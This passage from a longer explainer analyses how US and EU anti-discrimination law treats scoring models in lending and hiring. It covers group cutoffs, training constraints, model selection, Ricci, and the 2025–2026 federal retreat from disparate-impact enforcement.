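A state attorney general can demand a company's records without first persuading a judge, which a private plaintiff may have to do. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. Her office alleged that Earnest had not properly tested its models for discrimination. One model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which her office said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The office also alleged that Earnest automatically refused some applicants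 because of their immigration status.

Earnest's alleged use of college default rates resembles the example of the bank that scores everyone by ZIP code, because both practices judge a person partly by other people's defaults. But Earnest settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true or whether the default rates were needed to predict repayment.

Earnest agreed to set up regular testing and controls for its models, which goes further than Local Law 144's requirement to publish audit results. The testing could help future applicants, but it came too late for people Earnest had already refused.

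### Testing that nobody sees

Defenders of auditing and liability can reply that published audits and lawsuits don't show when deterrence works. If a company fixes its model because it fears being sued, there is no case to report, so fines and settlements reflect only the cases where deterrence failed.

There is some evidence that the law prompts private testing. pymetrics adopted its four-fifths limit to comply with federal guidelines, and lenders told Black, Bogen and colleagues about unpublished searches for alternative models. Some New York employers paid for audits they never posted. DLA Piper advises employers to have lawyers conduct a "privileged" review of their existing audits, meaning one they can generally keep from opponents in court. An employer might privately fix a problem the review finds, or might do nothing about it.

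The law also seems to have made some employers stop using the software. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some New York employers avoided these tools even without enforcement. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it didn't use them for jobs in the city. This is evidence that the law changes behavior, but not that it reduces discrimination. If biased managers read the résumés instead, applicants could be worse off.

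None of this evidence measures whether gaps between groups shrank because companies feared liability. To find out, researchers would need data on each group's outcomes before and after a law took effect, including from employers that publish nothing. Deterrence depends on companies expecting someone to sue. Federal agencies have withdrawn from disparate-impact enforcement, so lawsuits would now have to come mostly from states and private plaintiffs like Mobley.

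## Whether the law lets a model be adjusted by group

A company can narrow a gap between groups in several ways, and US law treats them differently even when they lead to similar approvals. Much depends on when in the process the company takes an applicant's group into account.

| Technique | How the company uses group data | Legal risk in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cutoffs or adjusted scores | To decide each case | Barred by statute for employment tests, and almost certainly illegal in lending |
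| Limits applied in training | To fit the model, but not to score anyone | Unsettled |
| Choice among group-blind models | To compare finished models | Lowest, though the Justice Department's recent reasoning could reach it |

### Separate cutoffs and adjusted scores

In the 1980s, many public employment offices in the US ranked people who took a federal aptitude test only against others of the same race, a practice known as race norming. If a score of 300 beat 60% of one group and 80% of another, the offices told employers that an applicant with that score was at the 60th or 80th percentile, depending on the applicant's race. Congress banned this in 1991. Under Section 703(l) of Title VII, an employer may not adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban has no exception for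 small adjustments or good motives.

That rules out the group thresholds of Hardt and colleagues for any hiring test. An employer might argue that a résumé-reading model is not a "test", but Title VII's general ban on disparate treatment would probably still apply.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no matching subsection, but it forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. If groups A and B are races, the separate thresholds that brought the invented lender to an impact ratio of 0.8 are plainly disparate treatment.

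The act does allow *special purpose credit programs*, which can lend to a disadvantaged group on terms that would otherwise be discriminatory. A for-profit lender could once reserve such a program for a racial group whose members would probably not get the credit otherwise, or would get it on worse terms. A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 bars for-profit programs from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. If a program uses another protected characteristic, such as age, the lender needs evidence that the characteristic would keep each participant from getting the credit without the program, and statistics about the group are not enough.

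NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by a consumer advocacy group, predicts that these conditions will practically eliminate for-profit programs. The requirements for nonprofit programs and programs authorized by law did not change.

### Group data used only in training

When a company uses a method like Agarwal and colleagues', the same rule applies to any two people with the same record, whatever their race or sex. This is the best argument that using the method is not disparate treatment. The opposing argument is that the developer chose the rule to change how many people from each group would pass.

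Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova (2018) examined how such a model affects individuals in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* They imagined an employer that has always hired on work experience. In the data, men have more experience than women, and hair length is related to sex but irrelevant to the job. When they trained a model to narrow the hiring gap without using anyone's sex at decision time, it favored applicants with long hair.

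Suppose the model treats long hair as worth two extra years of experience and raises the pass mark from six years to seven. A short-haired woman with six years of experience now loses a job she would have gotten, while a long-haired man with five years gains one. The limit was supposed to help women, but it has hurt this woman because of her hair length, which is unrelated to her work. Separate cutoffs for men and women would not have hurt her in this way.

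Lipton and colleagues also showed that if the other inputs reveal everyone's group, a flexible enough model can reproduce the decisions that separate cutoffs would make. If the inputs reveal it only partly, the model treats people arbitrarily within each group, as in the hair example. In general, separate cutoffs narrow a gap with less loss of accuracy.

So the technique that looks legally safer can be worse for applicants. A developer can reduce the problem by removing inputs unrelated to the job, but many real inputs, such as a gap in employment, may be relevant to the work and also correlated with sex. The finding weakens the claim that keeping group membership out of the final decision guarantees fair treatment, though it doesn't make separate cutoffs legal.

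### Choosing among models that ignore group

Suppose the lender has two equally profitable models for its second city, neither trained on group data. The current model approves 600 people in group A and 400 in group B, and the other approves 550 and 450. The lender could switch to the other model, looking at group outcomes only when it chooses between the two, as pymetrics did with its hiring models.

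This technique is the easiest to defend, because nobody's score depends on their group and the lender gives up nothing it needs. Under Title VII, an employer can be liable for refusing to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, so Congress must have expected employers to compare alternatives by their effects on groups. The remaining risk comes from the employer's motive, and *Ricci v. DeStefano* is the leading case on that issue.

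### The firefighters' exam

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had hired a company to design the exams around the jobs.

| Exam | White candidates who passed | Black candidates who passed | Hispanic candidates who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

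The impact ratios for Black candidates were 0.54 and 0.59. Under the city's rules, only the top scorers could fill the open posts, and none of those scorers was Black. The city feared a disparate-impact suit, so it threw out the results and promoted nobody. A group of white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

The Supreme Court ruled for them five to four in 2009. It held that the city had rejected the results because of race, which is disparate treatment, and that fear of a lawsuit did not excuse this. To reject results for that reason, an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The low ratios weren't enough, because the city could still have won if the exams were related to the job and there was no equally valid alternative with a smaller impact.

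One suggested alternative, reweighting the exams, closely resembles retuning a model. The written exam counted for 60% of the total score and the oral exam for 40%. With weights of 30% and 70%, three Black candidates would have been eligible for the open posts. The Court found no evidence that the 30/70 weighting was equally valid, and added that changing the weights could well have violated the 1991 ban on altering scores by race.

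But the Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The employer may not set the criteria, let people compete and then discard the results because of the race of those who did well.

Timing therefore matters when choosing a model. If the call centre compares candidate models on old data and picks one before anyone applies, it is designing a test. If it scores 400 applicants, dislikes the racial mix of the top 40 and switches models before sending out invitations, it is close to New Haven's position. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues concluded that the law may favor building fairness into a system from the start over correcting the system afterwards.

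Pauline Kim, a law professor, replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that *Ricci* does not bar audits. A company can check last year's results, find a problem and change the model for next year's applicants, who have not competed under the old one. That seems the better reading, because the firefighters had spent months studying for a particular exam, whereas next year's applicants have no claim to last year's model.

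### The case that balancing outcomes is discrimination

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, went much further than *Ricci*. Its opinion concerns employment, but the argument would apply to lending as well:

1. Almost every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group.
2. If an employer can be liable for the gap alone, whatever its intent, it has a strong incentive to make the gap disappear.
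3. An employer that changes a practice in order to alter the racial balance is acting because of race, even if the new practice is neutral on its face. It discriminates against the members of the group whose share it reduces.
4. The government may not pressure private employers into discrimination that the Constitution forbids the government itself to practice.

Suppose the invented lender switches to the 550-and-450 model only to raise its impact ratio. It now refuses at least 50 people in group A whom it would have approved under the old model. One of them can argue that she would have received a loan if the lender had not been counting approvals by race. She can argue this even though the new model does not use her race, because the lender used everyone's race when it chose the model.

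Under the 1978 federal guidelines, an employer whose test has an adverse impact is expected to validate it, which means showing through a formal study that it relates to the job. The Office counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for one type of study, 25 for another and 19 for a third. An employer with no adverse impact does not need a study, so employers have an incentive to even out their selection rates, which may be cheaper.

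The Office would keep disparate-impact liability only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination, with three limits. An employer would have to show only that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. A plaintiff would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap, and would also have to offer an alternative that is just as effective and costs no more. If either point were reasonably debatable, the employer's judgment would prevail. The lender's 550-and-450 model might meet the standard for an alternative, but the reweighted model, which earned 10% less, would not.

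The worry about quotas is one of the stronger parts of this argument because it has support in earlier decisions. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact liability but warned that, without safeguards such as proof that the defendant's own policy caused the disparity, it could lead to racial quotas. A fixed numerical limit on a model is the kind of response the Court warned about.

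The third step, the claim that race-neutral actions count as discrimination if their purpose is to change the racial balance, has less support. The Office cites a 2024 dissent that Justice Samuel Alito wrote when the Court declined to hear a challenge to a Virginia high school's new admissions policy, which a federal appeals court had upheld. The majority in *Inclusive Communities* said that housing authorities may pursue diversity with race-neutral tools and that awareness of race does not by itself invalidate their efforts.

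The Office also describes New Haven as facing liability whether it certified the results or discarded them. But the Supreme Court said that if the city certified the results and then faced a disparate-impact suit, it would have a defense, because discarding them would have been disparate treatment.

The opinion's third limit is also in tension with its general argument. Under that limit, courts have a reason to infer discrimination when an employer refuses an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap. But an employer that adopts the alternative because of the smaller gap may, under the general argument, be discriminating against the other group. The opinion doesn't explain how an employer could safely respond when offered such an alternative.

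The standard for business necessity is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The Office presumes that high school graduation requirements are related to the job, but the Court struck one down in that case. The Office responds that Duke Power's history created a serious risk of intentional discrimination. That may be true, but the Court wrote that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation".

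The Office bases its overall approach on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act as reaching only circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Court may one day read Title VII the same way, but it didn't do so in *Callais*, and Congress explicitly wrote disparate impact into Title VII.

### The case that removing a barrier is not discrimination

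Kim gives the fullest answer for algorithms in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). She argues that there is usually no neutral, correct model to begin with, although people who see every adjustment as a racial preference assume there is. A developer chooses the outcome to predict, the data and the inputs, and different reasonable choices favor different applicants. An applicant who would have passed under one version loses nothing she was entitled to when the company adopts another. On this view, a company that corrects data that understate one group's abilities is removing an unfair disadvantage.

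This argument works well for the redlining bank that scores people by ZIP code alone. If the bank starts using income and credit history, some people in the favored neighborhoods will lose loans, but only because they had benefited from a bad model. The argument works less well for the lender with two equally profitable models. Neither model corrects an error in the other, so the only reason to switch is the gap between groups. Kim can still say that nobody was entitled to the first model. The Office's best reply is that nobody is entitled to a particular job either, but an employer may not refuse someone because of her race.

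Hellman argues that the law does not forbid every use of race within an algorithm. A company might find that unstable housing predicts default for white applicants but not for Black applicants, who may have had to move for other reasons. It could then use race to decide how much weight to give housing history. Hellman thinks that using race to learn which other traits are informative is different from using it to give someone a better or worse result. Using race this way is appealing because it makes predictions more accurate for both groups. A court might not accept the distinction, though, since two applicants with identical housing records could get different scores because of their race.

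In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states published a broader defense of disparate impact, the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They call disparate impact a longstanding and constitutional tool, and say that civil rights laws "do not pit some people against others". They argue that looking at effects removes unnecessary barriers and can also expose disguised intentional discrimination. As they describe the law, it does not demand equal results, because companies may justify a disparate effect by the specific needs of their business.

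This answers the objection about quotas better than the objection about motive, because a company that can defend a gap doesn't have to remove it. But if the company changes its model anyway to avoid the expense of defending the gap, some people will lose out, and it is not obvious how the attorneys general would answer them.

On either account, a hard limit on the impact ratio is more open to legal challenge than a search for alternatives. A company that searches can say that it replaced an unnecessary practice. Once a company with a fixed limit has removed every barrier it can identify, its only reason to adjust the model further is to meet the limit.

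### What the statutes say and what agencies say

In 2025 and 2026, federal agencies retreated from disparate impact by changing how they interpret and enforce the law. Congress has not amended the statutes.

| Area | Statute | Federal agencies' position |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII has covered disparate impact explicitly since 1991 | The Justice Department would limit it to likely intentional discrimination |
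| Mortgages and other housing loans | The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it | The housing department proposed repealing its regulation in January 2026 |
| Other credit | The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention it, and the Supreme Court has not ruled | The CFPB has held since July 2026 that the act does not cover it |

#### Employment

The Office's opinion guides federal agencies, but courts don't have to follow it, and private plaintiffs can still sue. It also expressly excludes age discrimination, which a different statute covers, so it does not apply to the age claims against Workday.

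The EEOC plans to act on the opinion's conclusions by rescinding the 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026) describes two planned rules. One would withdraw the guidance on adverse impact and validation, and the other would end the duty to keep records of selection results by race and sex. The second must go through public comment first.

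National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency scheduled the final version of the first rule for November 2026 and its effective date for January 2027, but cautions that such dates are estimates. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review. Existing requirements stay in force until a final rule takes effect. In June 2026, the White House office that reviews regulations extended the government's authority to collect the records, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association.

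Rescission could hurt employers as well as help them. They would still have to show that a test with a disparate impact is related to the job, because the statute requires it, but they would lose the official method for doing so. National Law Review suggests that courts may keep treating the guidelines' validation principles as persuasive, and advises employers not to discard their records. The EEOC has said that the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. One of those agencies, the federal personnel office, has already removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, a change that took effect on July 31, 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. Federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures.

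The EEOC has rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, effective July 6, 2026. The guidelines had allowed employers to consider race or sex in some circumstances in response to an adverse impact. Employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on them as a defense, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court's decisions in *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987), which permitted some voluntary affirmative action plans, still stand. The Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later cases have undercut the two decisions. Even if they survive, they would be a risky basis for adjusting a scoring model by group, because the 1991 ban on adjusting test results came after both.

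#### Credit

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognized disparate impact since 1977. The new version states that the act does not provide for it. A lender still may not use a neutral factor as a stand-in for race if it designed or applied the factor intending to favor or harm a group. Under this reading, the redlining bank would remain liable if someone could prove that intent, but a bank that used ZIP codes out of habit would not.

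The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) rests mainly on the statute's wording. The act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and has none of the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other statutes. The CFPB acknowledges that House and Senate reports from the 1970s supported disparate-impact claims. The Senate report said courts could look at the effects of a creditor's practices and *Griggs* should serve as a guide.

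NCLC answers that Congress modeled the act on *Griggs* and amended it several times without objecting to the regulation, and that agencies and courts read the act the same way for nearly 50 years. This history favors the CFPB's critics, although the act's text favors the CFPB. The Supreme Court used both text and history in the 2015 housing case, but there they supported the same conclusion.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued on May 27, 2026, to overturn the rule. They didn't ask the judge to suspend it in the meantime, so it took effect on schedule. Both sides have agreed to seek a decision without a trial, and the last brief is due on January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a blog on financial regulation. A ruling before then is unlikely, and the loser will probably appeal. According to the blog, the case may reach the Supreme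 Court, where the conservative majority could well side with the CFPB.

Even if the rule survives, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a borrower could ask a court to reject the CFPB's view. She could also sue under state law or, if the loan is for a home, under the Fair Housing Act. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong credit discrimination statutes.

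According to Seyfarth, the EEOC intends to give priority to disparate treatment and rely on disparate impact as little as possible. A national company that adjusts its model by group now faces a higher risk of federal enforcement. Leaving a large gap between groups now carries less federal risk, but private plaintiffs and the states can still bring claims.

#### Colorado

States have had trouble writing special rules for algorithms. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 that required developers and users of high-risk systems, including those for lending and hiring, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The act defined such discrimination to include unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. The definition excluded using a system solely to test for bias, or to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

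The AI company xAI sued over the act, and Colorado replaced it. The state's general civil rights laws still apply to employers and lenders there, whether a person or a model makes the decision.

### The European Union

EU law calls disparate impact *indirect discrimination*. It occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of, for example, a particular racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The company can justify the rule by showing that it has a legitimate aim and that its means are appropriate and necessary. Because the means must be necessary, a court can consider less harmful alternatives, much as under Title VII. EU legislation has no four-fifths rule, so the invented lender's ratio of 0.67 would be evidence of a disadvantage but wouldn't trigger any presumption.

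The protection also depends on the characteristic. EU directives cover race and sex in both employment and services such as loans, but cover age, religion and disability only in employment. Member states can add protections in their own laws.

EU law is more open to *positive action*, meaning measures to offset a group's disadvantages, but it restricts employers' use of separate cutoffs. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer still had to consider each man's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could favor a less qualified candidate. A model that automatically accepted lower scores from women would be hard to justify under these rulings.

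The EU differs from the US most in its limits on data. EU privacy law treats racial or ethnic origin as a special category of sensitive data, which companies generally may not process. This makes it hard to measure gaps between racial or ethnic groups, let alone correct them. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates an exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include most systems for hiring and for assessing people's creditworthiness. These developers may process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, would be inadequate. They must also restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, delete them once the bias is corrected, and record why they were needed. Developers can test for gaps by sex or age without this exception, because neither is in the special category.

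The exception allows a developer to use the data, but it doesn't settle which corrections are lawful. Reweighting training data by ethnic origin might comply with the AI Act and still face a challenge under the equality directives, so the law on training is uncertain in Europe, as it is in the United States.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in hiring and lending from August 2026 to December 2027. These duties include examining training data for biases that could lead to discrimination and taking steps to prevent them. Until the duties apply, European applicants have to rely mainly on older discrimination and privacy laws, under which a rejected applicant may struggle to obtain the data she needs to show a gap between groups.
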